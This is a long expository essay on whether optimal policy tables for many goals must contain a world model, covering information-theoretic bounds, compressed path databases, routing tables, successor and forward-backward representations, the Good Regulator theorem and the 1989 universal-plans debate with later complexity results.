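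The result also holds for any other prior that treats the action labels alike. Someone who knows that the environment is a slippery corridor has a different prior, and learns nothing about how slippery the floor is from the column of four R's. With a uniform prior over all environments with four states and two actions, a person would learn four bits from the same column.

A next-step goal is a reward collected after one step, so if the agent may start in any state, an observer with a uniform prior gains 46 bits from each table. This does not contradict Richens and colleagues' result that optimal choices for next-step goals put no bound on any single transition probability.

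Both results are correct, because information can make some values less likely without ruling any out. For example, we can mix one part in a million of the true dynamics into dynamics where the choice of action makes no difference. The rest of the mixture adds the same amount to every action's chance of reaching a given set of states, so the best action stays the same. All the tables for next-step goals are therefore unchanged, although the probabilities in the mixture can be almost anything. An observer with a uniform prior can consider such a mixture very improbable, but the tables don't exclude it.

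### How many ordinary tables it takes to fix a model

G policy tables contain G·S·log2 A bits, so they can't convey more than that about the environment. Dense dynamics, in which any state can follow any other, have S·A·(S − 1) independent probabilities. Suppose an observer with a uniform prior wants b bits of information about each one, enough to halve the remaining possibilities b times per probability. The tables must then supply S·A·(S − 1)·b bits, so the number of tasks must be at least

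A·(S − 1)·b / log2 A.

Tables that together take fewer bits than a patternless model can't determine it. For 20 states, 5 actions and b = 8, the model takes 15,200 bits, so the minimum is 328 tasks. The expression for this minimum is the same as the one for the crossover size for dense dynamics, because both divide the bits in the model by the bits in one table.

This rules out reconstructing such a model from the goals of reaching each single state. An environment with the test environment's dimensions has 20 of these goals, and their tables contain at most 929 bits, about 6% of what the model requires. A larger environment has more single-state goals, but the ratio of model size to table size grows just as fast, so the share stays at about log2 A/(A·b). The value of log2 A/A is at most 0.53 for any number of actions. Therefore, except in environments with only two or three states, state-indexed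 tables for all the single-state goals can't determine dense random dynamics even to one bit per probability.

The minimum of 328 tasks depends on the uniform prior and on what precision means. An observer who knows that the environment is a walled grid needs only one bit per cell, which is less than a single policy table can hold. The 20 probabilities in each row must add up to 1, so most are small, and the observer knows this in advance. Determining each one to the nearest 1/256 therefore takes roughly 9,500 bits instead of 15,200, which lowers the minimum to about 206 tasks.

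The minimum holds even if the tables aren't optimal, because a worse table of the same length has no more bits. Harwood and colleagues' result that one table conveys its full S·log2 A bits requires exact optimality. They don't establish how much a nearly optimal policy conveys, and consider only deterministic policies without memory.

Overlap between tasks can raise the number needed to determine the model far above the minimum. Doubling every reward, for example, creates a new task with the same optimal table, which adds no information. Even the tables for all the next-step goals, which contain over 3,000 times as many bits as the 15,200-bit model, don't determine it.

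The theorem's own goals avoid this problem because each is a bet on a single probability, and the bets are placed at finely spaced odds. But they are inefficient in another way, because each goal adds at most one bit to the table, apart from the shared directions, while a table for an ordinary reward has 46 bits.

### Agents that randomise or cannot see where they are

An agent could toss a coin for each opening move instead of storing 100,000 answers. It would pick the better bet half the time, so it would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, which is a failure rate of at most 1/2. Its opening moves would carry no information about the environment.

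Cifuentes proves that this hedging works only at failure rates of 1/2 or more. At lower rates, the agent must choose the safer bet more than half the time whenever one bet is much safer than the other. An observer who knows the agent's probabilities for each opening move can then find where its preference changes, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. Deterministic agents can't hedge this way, so the 2025 theorem applies to them at any failure rate below 1. But an agent with a source of random numbers can drop all 100,000 answers from its table if its users accept half the best possible success rate.

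Cifuentes also extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe. In the proof, the agent moves at random instead of following directions back to a state. A random walk eventually reaches every state, and the goals have no deadline, so this agent is as likely to succeed as one that takes the shortest route. The table therefore doesn't need the 930 bits of directions, and only the opening moves matter.

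The theorem therefore holds even in a world where every state looks the same. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive and explains that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in such a world could be optimal without knowing anything about the dynamics. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false. The proof relies entirely on how well the agent bets and doesn't use its skill at navigating.

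### Agents that are reliable only in places

The theorems of Richens and colleagues and of Cifuentes assume that one failure rate holds for every goal in the family. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption is too strong. They prove that a suboptimal deterministic policy that uses only the current state and the goal exceeds any given failure rate below 1 once the goals are long enough.

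The proof takes a goal on which the agent falls short and builds a longer goal that repeats it. Suppose the agent's chance of success is 99% of the best possible. If the longer goal requires it to succeed N times, returning to the start between successes, its chance relative to the best is at most 0.99^N, which is below one half after 69 repetitions and below 1% after 459.

The conference summary of *World Models in Pieces* describes uniform reliability on all possible goals as impossible in complex environments, but the proof covers only non-optimal agents without memory and needs goals of unlimited depth. The 2025 theorem includes agents with memory and fixes a maximum depth. State-indexed tables already have zero chance of success on goals as short as the corridor's there-and-back task. For agents with memory, the argument is a reason to doubt that one failure rate will hold over long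 goals, but it isn't a proof.

As an alternative, Lu and colleagues certify transitions one at a time. Their either-or goals require exactly r successes in n visits, or exactly r + 1. These two outcomes are equally likely when P = (r + 1)/(n + 1), so the point where the agent switches locates the probability on an evenly spaced grid. For a certified transition, they prove that the error is at most

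1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For an optimal agent and 50 visits, the bound is just under 0.01. But the second term doesn't shrink as the number of visits grows. Neighbouring counts have nearly equal chances over a wide range, so even a small failure rate allows the agent to switch in the wrong place. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the bound never falls below 0.03, whereas the 2025 bound continues towards zero. Lu and colleagues recommend their method for small failure rates and moderate depths. At n = 100 they report a bound of 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the 2025 formula. Part of this gap arises because n counts visits in their formula and goal depth in the 2025 one.

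The method was tested on agents that planned with incomplete models of a maze with 625 states. With a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly optimal routes. With a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops. Certification requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, and passes a transition only if that value lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. Low errors among the certified transitions therefore partly result from this selection.

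Some outside check of this kind is hard to avoid. Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, someone can construct false dynamics under which the same behavior would count as competent. The extraction procedure will turn any table of opening moves, even one filled in at random, into a list of probabilities. Those probabilities describe the environment only if the table succeeds at its goals.

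A table can likewise hold a world model in pieces. If it contains the 50 correct opening moves for one transition in the 20-state environment, anyone can read that transition's probability from those moves but can learn very little about the other 1,999.

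## Can the tables be compressed without turning into a model?

The policy tables for all 10,000 goals in the walled grid take up 200 million bits, but a short program can print them all from the 10,000-bit map. That program is not a table, because it has to compute a route before it can give a move. Many forms of storage lie between the full tables and the program, and some are much smaller than the full tables but still find moves by lookup.

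### The shortest description of all the tables

The usual measure of how far something can be compressed is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, which Buhrman, Hoepman and Vitányi, in *Space-Efficient Routing Tables for Almost All Networks and the Incompressibility Method*, define as the length of the shortest program that prints it without any input. One program that prints a full set of policy tables contains the dynamics model, the planner and the list of tasks, along with a loop that runs the planner on each task and prints the result. The shortest program can't be longer than this one, so

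C(tables) ≤ model + planner + task list + c,

where C is the Kolmogorov complexity and c is the length of the loop.

In the walled grid, the map and a 1,000-byte planner take 18,000 bits, less than one plain policy table. If every cell is a goal, the task list is an instruction to count from 1 to 10,000. If only some cells are goals, the list can mark them with one bit per cell, which takes at most 10,000 bits. Excluding the loop, the description therefore takes at most 28,000 bits for any set of goal cells, while each plain table adds another 20,000. The bound doesn't help for tasks with an arbitrary reward in every cell, because their descriptions are longer than their policy tables.

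The compressed size of the tables also has a lower limit when the model can be calculated from them, as with the bets in the theorem of Richens and colleagues. A program that prints the tables, combined with the extraction procedure, forms a program that prints the model. The tables' shortest description can therefore be shorter than the model's by at most the length of that procedure. Compressing such tables as far as possible gives a description about as long as that of the model, specified to the precision that the bets allow, though the result may not look like a model.

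Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but saving running time is the main reason to have a table. To read one entry from the 18,000-bit description, the agent has to run the planner. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of information for observers with limited computing power, and argues that computation can create information for them. For an agent that must move within a millisecond, the tables may well contain useful information that the map does not, even though the map determines every entry.

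### How short can a table get and still be a table?

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* sets a minimum length for any lookup table. It defines a lookup table as a program that stores a representation of each input and its output, and searches the list for the right pair. The program may replace these inputs and outputs with short codewords, and may include a fixed routine that translates them.

Suppose the table has m entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and codeword i has length l_i and appears n_i times. The table's length is then the sum of n_i × l_i. The codewords can't all be short, because the program must be able to tell where each one ends. The Kraft–McMillan inequality expresses this limit:

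Σ 2^(−l_i) ≤ 1.

A one-bit codeword uses half the allowance and a two-bit codeword uses a quarter, so the codewords 0, 10 and 11 use all of it and leave no room for a fourth. McMillan proved in 1956 that the limit holds for every code that can be decoded in only one way (TU Berlin, *Prefix Codes and Kraft's Inequality*).

The essay then finds the lengths that make the table as short as possible within this limit. The solution is l_i = log2(m/n_i), so a codeword that appears twice as often should be one bit shorter. The minimum length of the table is

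L_min = Σ n_i log2(m/n_i) = m × H,

where H is the entropy of the entries, the average number of bits needed to specify one of them when only their frequencies are known.

In the essay's worked example, a black box contains a million-bit program and appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If all the inputs and outputs in a test are different, every codeword appears once, and a table with m entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, takes at least m log2 m bits. That reaches a million bits at about 63,000 entries, or 31,500 inputs, so a box that gives correct answers for more inputs than that can't be using a table of this kind.

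The bound is too strict for policy tables, because they don't have to store their inputs. If a policy table for the 100 by 100 grid contains each of the four actions 2,500 times, the essay's formula allots about 143,000 bits to the 10,000 inputs and 30,000 to the outputs, for a minimum of about 173,000 bits. But a plain array can hold the same policy in 20,000 bits. A box of 100,000 bits that gave the right move in every cell would therefore fail the essay's test for a table, even though it could contain such an array.

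The compressed size of an array depends only on the entropy of its outputs, which is determined by how often each action appears, regardless of where. In a grid without walls, an agent can reach the top right corner by going right along its row and then up the last column. This policy has 9,900 entries for "right" and 100 for "up", counting the idle entry in the corner as "up". Its entropy is about 0.08 bits per entry, or 808 bits in total. To get close to this total, a code has to use one codeword for a long block of entries, because a separate codeword for each entry takes at least one bit. If the goal is in the middle of the grid, about half the entries are "right" and half are "left", and the total rises to about 10,800 bits, even though the policy is hardly more complicated.

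A program that uses position can therefore be shorter than the entropy bound. Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether such a program would still be a table. One argued that there is a spectrum, giving the example of a program that reduces its input to a remainder and then looks up the result. Another wrote that, for most practical purposes, computing a function is just compressing its lookup table very well.

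The essay's author replied that someone can point to the row for a particular input in a table, even a compressed one, but not in a program that computes the function directly. The author accepted that hybrids exist, but wouldn't count a program as a whole as a lookup table if it calculates the remainder and then uses a ten-row table, because the calculation captures something important about the function. The author also argued that the distinction helps to predict behavior, because a finite table must fail on some input if the number of possible inputs is unlimited. But the author saw little difference between a table that covers every possible input and any other way of computing the function. A complete set of policy tables for a fixed grid and a fixed list of goals is such a case.

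A third commenter suggested counting only distinct outputs, since a program can map many inputs to the same row. The author agreed that this is the right bound for ruling out tables anywhere in a program. But for an agent with four actions, the bound rules out almost nothing, because four two-bit entries take only eight bits.

### Compressed path databases

Game programmers have compressed complete sets of policy tables by grouping nearby goals. *Ultra-Fast Optimal Pathfinding without Runtime Search* (Botea, 2011) does this for 120 maps from the video game *Baldur's Gate*. For each starting tile, Botea's program labels every other tile with the first move on a shortest path to it. It then divides the map into rectangles in which all the open tiles have the same label, and stores one move per rectangle. This saves space because nearby goals usually share a first move. In Botea's example, a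 driver leaving Montreal probably sets off in the same direction for any address in San Diego.

The following sizes are for the two maps whose tile counts Botea reports. They assume that each stored move takes three bits, since there are eight possible moves, and that each rectangle takes 39 bits, which is enough for its corners and its move.

| | 9,836 open tiles | 51,586 open tiles |
|---|---|---|
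| A move for every start and goal | 36 MB | 1 GB |
| Number of rectangles | 184,034 | about 5 million |
| Compressed database | 0.9 MB | 25 MB |
| The map, at one bit per tile | at most 13 KB | at most 13 KB |

Botea gives 2 GB as the uncompressed size for the larger map, but his layout records every move twice. Without the duplicates, the rectangles save a factor of about 40 on both maps. (His actual program used full-size integers for everything, which made the compressed database 100 MB instead of 25 MB and would have made the uncompressed one about 20 GB.)

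The compressed database for the larger map uses about 0.07 bits per move. To match this, a code based only on move frequencies would need a single move to make up more than 99% of the entries. Even so, the database is about 2,000 times as large as the map. It also seems to grow at the same rate as the plain tables, with the square of the number of open tiles. The larger map has 5.2 times as many open tiles as the smaller one and about 27 times as many rectangles. Two maps are too few to establish a rule, but here compression reduced the size only by a constant factor.

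The database is not quite a lookup table by the essay's definition, because one rectangle covers many goals instead of each goal having its own row. It also isn't a dynamics model in the usual sense, since no entry records where a move leads. If a bomb destroys a bridge, rectangles for starting tiles all over the map can become wrong at once. Botea suggests that an agent could search for a way around a new obstacle on reaching it, and leaves repairing the database to future work.

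In return for the extra storage, the agent finds a move quickly. On the largest map, it checks an average of about six rectangles to find the one containing its goal. The database was up to 700 times faster on average than A*, a standard search method, for paths of similar length. Building the database took about 40 minutes for the largest map and less than eight minutes for each of the others.

Later researchers have reduced the size further. *Path planning with compressed all-pairs shortest paths data* (2013) reports up to a fivefold improvement on game maps and the road map of Australia. *Compressing Optimal Paths with Run Length Encoding* describes storing each unbroken run of the same move as a single entry, and gives fast methods that compress optimally when the network is a tree. But in another paper on compressing these databases, Chiari, Zhao, Botea and colleagues still describe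 memory as a possible bottleneck for large game maps.

### Networks without a pattern

Game maps compress well because neighbouring tiles have similar routes. Buhrman and colleagues studied communication networks without this regularity. Each node holds a *routing table* that gives the next link a message should take to reach each destination. Together, these tables are the same as a set of policy tables, with nodes as states, destinations as goals and links as actions.

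A network of n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so a list with one bit for each possible link describes it completely. For almost all networks, no program much shorter than this list can print it. Fewer than 2^(k−10) programs are more than ten bits shorter than a k-bit list, so they can print fewer than one in a thousand of the possible lists. Buhrman and colleagues prove that in networks whose lists can't be shortened much, every node has links to about half of the others, and any two nodes are at most two links apart.

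They then show that the routing table at a node needs at least about n/2 bits, even if the node already knows its neighbours. If a destination w is not a neighbour of node u, the shortest path between them has two links. So if the table at u routes messages for w through v, then v must have a link to w. The table therefore reveals one link for each of the roughly n/2 destinations that are not neighbours of u. Someone could delete those n/2 bits from the description of the network and recover them from the table. If the table were much shorter than n/2 bits, the table and the remaining bits together would describe the network in fewer bits than possible.

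All n tables together therefore need at least about n²/2 bits, which is also what it takes to describe the network. Buhrman and colleagues show that 3n bits per node are enough, because a node can usually choose between many shortest paths. Each of its lowest-numbered neighbours links to about half of the destinations that the earlier ones miss, so a table that always picks the lowest-numbered suitable neighbour contains mostly small numbers, which take few bits to store. For 1,000 nodes, this reduces the tables from about nine million bits to three million, compared with half a million for the network's description. These figures leave out smaller terms, which may matter at this size.

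Tables that list every optimal link, not just one, can't be compressed this way. Each takes about n²/4 bits, which is half the description of the whole network. The table at node u shows whether each neighbour v of u has a link to each destination w that isn't a neighbour of u, because v is on the list for w exactly when they are linked. The n tables together take n³/4 bits, or 250 million for 1,000 nodes. Most of this is repetition between nodes, because one copy of the network and a planner could regenerate all the tables.

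Two changes to the problem make the tables much smaller. If messages may take routes up to twice as long as the shortest path, one node can keep a full table while the others store only the way to that node. This takes about n log2 log2 n + 3n bits in total, or roughly 6,000 bits for 1,000 nodes. Another option is to give each node a longer name that includes a few of its neighbours. A sender then looks for one of those nodes among its own neighbours, and the total is on the order of n(log2 n)² bits, including the names. In both schemes, nodes know their neighbours without storing them, so the tables leave out part of the network's description.

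### Summaries that serve many rewards

Another way to save space is to store predictions of where a policy will take the agent, which don't depend on the reward. Suppose the four-cell corridor is dry, the agent always goes right, and each step counts half as much as the one before. Starting from cell 1, its weighted number of visits to the four cells is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. (The agent stays in cell 4 forever, so the last figure is the sum 0.125 + 0.0625 + ...) If cell 4 gives a reward of 8 per visit, the policy is worth 8 × 0.25 = 2. If cell 2 also gives a reward of 4, the policy is worth 4. These numbers of visits are a *successor representation*, and they give the value of this one policy for any reward.

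*Successor features* are a smaller version of the same idea. The designer chooses d features of a state, such as its coordinates, and the agent stores the weighted total it expects to collect of each feature. This takes S·A·d numbers for one policy and lets the agent evaluate that policy for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. Touati and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* that reaching arbitrary goal states would require one feature per state. With d equal to S, the table has S²·A numbers, as many as Kaelbling's table for every goal.

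Their alternative, the *forward-backward representation*, learns the features as well. It consists of two functions, F and B, that produce lists of d numbers. B describes how an agent can reach a state and action, and F describes where the agent will go from one. When someone specifies a reward r, the agent averages r(s, a) × B(s, a) over its past experience, which gives a list z that stands for the task. It then estimates the value of each action as

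Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z,

and takes the action with the highest value.

Training makes F and B predict the visits of the policy that results from this choice. If the predictions are exact, Q gives the policy's true values. The policy then takes the best action according to its own values, so it is optimal. The agent therefore gets an optimal policy for any reward without planning.

As a table, B takes S·A·d numbers, and F would take that many again for every task. Since F's table for one task would be d times the size of a separate value table, the method saves space only if a neural network can represent F compactly across tasks. Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact solution exists in a finite environment if d is larger than S·A. In the 100 by 100 grid, d would then exceed 40,000, and B alone would take over 1.6 billion numbers. They also argue that d = 2n is enough for navigation on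 an n-dimensional grid, so d would be four here.

In their experiments, about 100 dimensions were enough to navigate in the video game *Ms. Pacman*, where the agent saw only the screen. Performance improved as d increased, and at the best setting it matched methods that train specifically to reach goals. The same representation also handled tasks those methods can't take on after training, such as avoiding forbidden areas or going to the nearer of two targets. In a maze with four rooms, however, 25 dimensions were too few, and the agent often stopped next to its goal. A short list z can't distinguish all rewards, and the details it loses tend to be local.

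Touati and Ollivier call their representation "akin to a model of the environment", although it never generates a sequence of states. An exact version contains the dynamics, as the corridor shows. If we subtract the starting visit from the row for cell 1 and double the rest, we get 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. This is the row for cell 2, so going right from cell 1 must lead to cell 2. On a slippery floor, the result would be a mixture of the rows for cells 1 and 2, weighted by the transition probabilities. An exact forward-backward representation covers every action, so the same calculation recovers the whole dynamics model.

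The calculation breaks down when d is small, because a representation with fewer than S·A dimensions cannot exactly reproduce the predictions for all S·A state-action pairs. The approximation keeps long-range patterns but blurs local ones, and single-step transitions are the most local. A 100-dimensional representation therefore models where the agent can get to in the long run, but it may predict the result of the next move poorly.

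Training F and B is circular, because they have to predict the behavior of policies that depend on F. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a one-step version that avoids this. It learns F and B from recorded moves, including the action that followed each one, so they describe the behavior in the data. It then uses them to derive a policy for each task. This single improvement step doesn't generally produce an optimal policy, so the simpler training loses the original guarantee.

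### When limited memory forces a model

Wentworth's theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* explains why a summary for many tasks would come to resemble a model. In the theorem, the agent has to fill its memory before it learns its task. The unknown "system" in the proof can be the map of the grid instead of a current state, in which case the agent fills its memory by exploring.

If two different explorations leave the agent with the same probabilities for what the map is like, the best choices are the same in every task, so the smallest memory is the same after both. If the explorations leave the agent with different probabilities, Wentworth assumes that the tasks are rich enough for the best choices to differ in at least one of them. An agent with the same memory after both explorations would make the same choices in that task, so its choices would fall short of the best after at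 least one of the explorations. The smallest memory therefore corresponds one-to-one with the agent's probabilities for the map.

For example, an agent may find out during exploration whether a certain cell is a wall. The agent has to remember this if the cell lies on the only short route to some goal, but the smallest memory leaves it out if it makes no difference to any task. The theorem can therefore show only that the agent must keep the parts of the map that affect its choices.

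An agent that stores a plain policy table for every goal meets most of these conditions. It acts optimally, it fills its memory before it learns the task, and its family of goals can be as rich as we like. It seems to violate only the condition about the smallest memory, since it uses 200 million bits when 10,000 would be enough.

Whether it violates that condition depends on how we measure memory. Wentworth requires the memory to hold as little *information* as possible, but it can still take up more storage than necessary. If the agent has explored the whole grid and always breaks ties the same way, its tables are a fixed function of the map. They contain no information beyond what the tasks require, however often they repeat it. By Wentworth's measure, they are already a smallest memory, and the theorem's conclusion holds for them because each set of tables corresponds to one set of beliefs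 about everything that matters to the tasks. In the theorem, "model" means only this correspondence, so the memory doesn't have to be laid out like a map. Wentworth wrote in the comments that he was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the system's structure.

Tables do violate the condition if they record chance details of how the agent explored. Suppose two routes to a goal are equally short and the agent keeps whichever it found first. Two explorations of the same grid can then produce different tables, and the difference reflects how the agent explored, which it doesn't need to know for any task.

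The premise rules out plain tables only if it limits storage in bits. For example, an agent with room for 30,000 bits can hold the map and a 1,000-byte planner, but it can't hold plain tables for more than one goal.

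## What happens when the states themselves are too many to list?

The 100 by 100 grid has only 10,000 states, so even its wasteful tables fit in 25 megabytes. Many environments have far more states, because each state is a combination of separate facts. A water system with 100 valves, each open or closed, has 2^100 states, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and one more valve would double that number. A table with a row for every state is too large to store even for a single task, although a description of the dynamics may still fit in a small file.

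### One local rule per variable

The file is small if the next position of each valve depends on only a few of the others. A common format for such dynamics is the *dynamic Bayes net*, which Allender, Arora and colleagues used in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (2002). Each yes-or-no fact is a variable with a few *parents*, the variables whose current values affect its next value. For each action and combination of the parents' values, the model stores the probability that the variable will be "yes" at the next step. The planner calculates the probability of a whole next state by multiplying 100 such numbers, one for each valve.

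Suppose each of the 100 valves has five parents, the agent has four actions, and each probability takes 16 bits. Five parents can take 2^5 = 32 combinations of values, so the model needs 100 × 4 × 32 × 16 = 204,800 bits, or about 26 kilobytes. A list of each valve's parents adds at most another 13,300 bits. One policy table, at two bits per state, needs about 2.5 × 10^30 bits.

The table becomes larger than the model long before there are 100 valves. With 13 valves and the same kind of rules, one policy table takes 16,384 bits and the model takes 26,624. With 14 valves, the table takes 32,768 bits and the model takes 28,672, so the crossover size drops below one task and stays there as more valves are added.

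The model is small because of its format. Stored as a plain array with a probability for every state, action and next state, the same dynamics would take about 10^62 bits, far more than the policy table. A fair comparison should also consider whether the policy has a short description in some better format.

A short rule can sometimes replace the table. Zhu and colleagues describe an environment in which each action flips two bits of the state and the only reward is for reaching all zeros. In the water system, this would mean turning two valves at a time until all 100 are closed. The agent can succeed only if the number of open valves is even, and its best move is to close any two that are open. This rule replaces a table with 2^100 rows. Constant-depth circuits need exponential size to tell whether the number of ones is even or odd, but a circuit that processes the bits one after another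 can do it in about 100 simple steps.

### The debate over universal plans

In 1989, *AI Magazine* published a dispute over whether policies for realistic environments usually have such short descriptions. Two years earlier, Marcel Schoppers had proposed controlling robots in unpredictable surroundings with *universal plans*. A universal plan is prepared in advance and gives an action the robot can carry out immediately in every situation it could meet, so it is a policy for one goal. One of his examples was a world of toy blocks that a baby occasionally knocks over.

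Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued that such plans must grow exponentially with the complexity of the environment. He allowed for the possibility that a designer would store the plan as a logic circuit instead of a list, and counted the circuits. If a robot has n yes-or-no sensors and only has to decide whether to act, each of the 2^n situations can have either answer, so there are 2^(2^n) possible plans. A circuit consists of g gates with two inputs each. There are 16 types of gate, and each input can come from any of the n sensors or g gates, as can the circuit's output, so there are at most

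16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

circuits. Each circuit expresses only one plan. As long as there are far fewer circuits than plans, almost all plans need more than g gates. The next table gives the size at which the number of circuits catches up.

| Sensors | Situations | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 63 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 31,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | about 7 × 10^27 |

Ginsberg rounds this to "on the order of 2^n" gates. The formula gives a number smaller by a factor of nearly 2n, but it still grows exponentially.

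Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine blocks so that their letters spell "fruitcake". There are more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements of the blocks, and a universal plan needs a move for each. Nils Nilsson had already built a plan for this problem, but its sensors reported how much of the word was complete and which block to move first. Ginsberg objected that these sensors were designed for the problem. Any universal plan is small if it has a sensor that reports "take action 1 now".

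He also noticed that his argument seemed to rule out planners, since a computer that runs a planner is itself a collection of gates. He answered that people manage to work out what to do, so a program might too, as long as the environment behaves predictably.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that this concession defeats the argument. The count applies to arbitrary functions of any kind, so it would also prove vision impossible because an image has too many pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure, and he saw every reason to expect structure in the relation between what an agent perceives and what it should do. He added that if an agent has even a little memory, its actions aren't a fixed function of its current sensor readings.

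To make the point, he wrote a program called Blockhead in one day. It copies any stack of labelled blocks, which includes the fruitcake problem as a special case. He ran it with 45 blocks, which have 45! (about 10^56) arrangements, and it acts correctly in all of them. Its central circuit, which has 152 gates, controls a visual system that can place a few markers on the scene, move them, and report what lies under them. To find the bottom of a stack, for example, Blockhead moves a marker down one block at a time until it reaches the table, then moves it up one. When the block it needs is under others, it puts them on the table one by one without recording which they are.

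Chapman writes that Blockhead has no world model and doesn't need one, because nearly everything in one would be irrelevant to the task. The count of 152 gates excludes the visual system, which can find a block with a given letter anywhere in the scene. In his program, the visual system reads the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. A weaker version of the objection to Nilsson's sensors therefore applies. But apart from reading letters, the visual operations are not specific to stacking blocks, and none of them outputs the move to make.

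In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, Schoppers (1989) defended his universal plans on different grounds, as caches, which store results so that a program doesn't have to calculate them again. The plans store reactions for whole classes of situations, which shortens the average time to choose a response but takes more space. He found both extremes of this trade-off undesirable and argued for using more space than Ginsberg would.

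In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that specify an action in every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. His original article had attacked only the first kind. He had written that it was impractical for an agent to prepare a response to every situation, but that he would not argue against preparing for all the reasonably likely ones, or even the "vaguely likely" ones.

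### Almost all tables, and the ones that arise

Much of the disagreement arises because the claims are about different sets of tables. In the water system, the model's probabilities have 2^204,800 possible settings. If the parents, the goal and the planner are fixed, each setting leads to one policy table, so at most 2^204,800 different tables can arise. There are 4^(2^100) possible tables in total, or about 2^(2.5 × 10^30). Ginsberg's count is correct for almost all of those tables, but it would remain correct even if every table that arises from local rules had a tiny circuit.

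Chapman and Schoppers made their claim about structured tables, and *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) gives figures for how much structure saves. Schoppers estimates that the average plan for an environment with w states grows in proportion to w/log w. A world of N blocks has roughly N^N states, but his universal plans for it grow only as N^3. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N^3 is 729. He attributes the saving to variables in the plan's rules that can stand for any object. For example, the single rule "if some block x is on top of the block you need, move x to the table" covers every pair of blocks.

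These examples show that some structured tables have short descriptions. They leave open whether local rules for the dynamics guarantee a short description of the policy.

### Small, fast and complete

Jonsson and Bäckström judged that the debate had not settled the question and replaced it with one they could answer by proof in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996). Their environments consist of yes-or-no variables, and each action has a fixed result. They require a universal plan to suggest only moves that are possible in the current state and to announce success exactly when the agent has reached the goal. A plan is *acceptance-complete* if it eventually reaches the goal from every state where the goal is reachable. It doesn't have to take a short route, and it may run forever from states where the goal is unreachable.

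A plan counts as small and fast if its size, working memory and running time are all *polynomial*, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the environment's description. For 100 variables, 100^3 is a million, while 2^100 is about 10^30. The main theorem is that small, fast universal plans cannot be acceptance-complete in general unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses.

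The polynomial hierarchy sorts questions into levels of increasing difficulty. The lowest level contains questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The next includes questions about whether a solution exists that a computer could check quickly, such as a solution to a large sudoku. Above that are questions like "Do I have a move that wins against every reply?", and each higher level adds another round of moves and replies. If the hierarchy collapses, extra rounds stop making questions harder beyond some level, so a question with 50 rounds could be no harder than one with two or three. Most specialists believe the hierarchy doesn't collapse, but nobody has proved it.

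The proof encodes a hard puzzle in the starting state of a simple environment. The puzzle has n switches and a list of three-part conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on". Solving it means deciding whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Each part of a condition can name any switch as on or off, so there are (2n)^3 = 8n^3 possible conditions.

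In the environment, the agent can set each switch once, and it can tick a condition if at least one of the condition's three parts is true. The goal is to have every possible condition ticked. To pose a particular puzzle, we start the agent with every condition outside the puzzle already ticked. Every puzzle with n switches is therefore a different starting state of the same environment, with the same goal. With ten switches, the environment has 8,020 variables, two for each switch and one for each of the 8,000 conditions.

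With a small, fast and acceptance-complete universal plan for this goal, someone could solve any puzzle with n switches by starting in the matching state and following the plan. Every move sets one more variable, and no move clears one, so the plan must succeed or give up within 8n^3 + 2n moves. A single stored object of moderate size would then quickly solve every puzzle with n switches. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had already proved that if such an object exists for every n, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level.

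The theorem holds however long it took to find the object, and even if no program could find it. It therefore applies to every way of compressing a policy table, including the variables in Schoppers's rules, as long as the agent can read its moves quickly. The environment in the proof is also very simple, since each action has at most two preconditions.

Jonsson and Bäckström contrast this with a 1994 theorem by Bart Selman. Selman showed that, under a similar assumption, some goals in the blocks world have no small, fast universal plan that always takes the fewest moves. Blockhead doesn't contradict the theorem, because it only has to finish the stack, in any number of moves. But in the switch environment, small, fast plans fail to reach the goal at all from some states where the goal is reachable.

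### Paying in space or in time

The problem becomes easy if either the space limit or the time limit is dropped. Without the space limit, the designer can work out the best move for every state and store the results in a decision tree. The agent then finds its move by checking each variable once. Without the time limit, a planning program of fixed length can search for a shortest plan each time the agent has to move, output the plan's first action, and discard the rest.

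This planner needs little memory, even though the shortest plan may have an exponential number of steps. To show this, Jonsson and Bäckström rely on a 1970 theorem by Walter Savitch. To find out whether the agent can get from one state to another in at most 2^k moves, the planner tries every state as a possible midpoint and checks whether each half takes at most 2^(k−1) moves. It checks the halves in the same way, one after the other, so it can reuse the same memory for both. For 100 variables, it stores only about 100 midpoints at a time, of 100 bits each.

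If the valves in the water system always respond in the same way, each entry in the model needs one bit instead of 16, so the model shrinks to 12,800 bits. The agent can then choose between options with very different resource requirements.

| Method | Long-term storage | Working memory | Worst-case time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy table as a decision tree | at least 2.5 × 10^30 bits | almost none | 100 questions |
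| Model, with a planner that marks every state it has visited | 12,800 bits | over 10^30 bits | around 10^30 steps |
| Model, with a planner that searches by midpoints | 12,800 bits | around 10,000 bits | over 10^3,000 steps |

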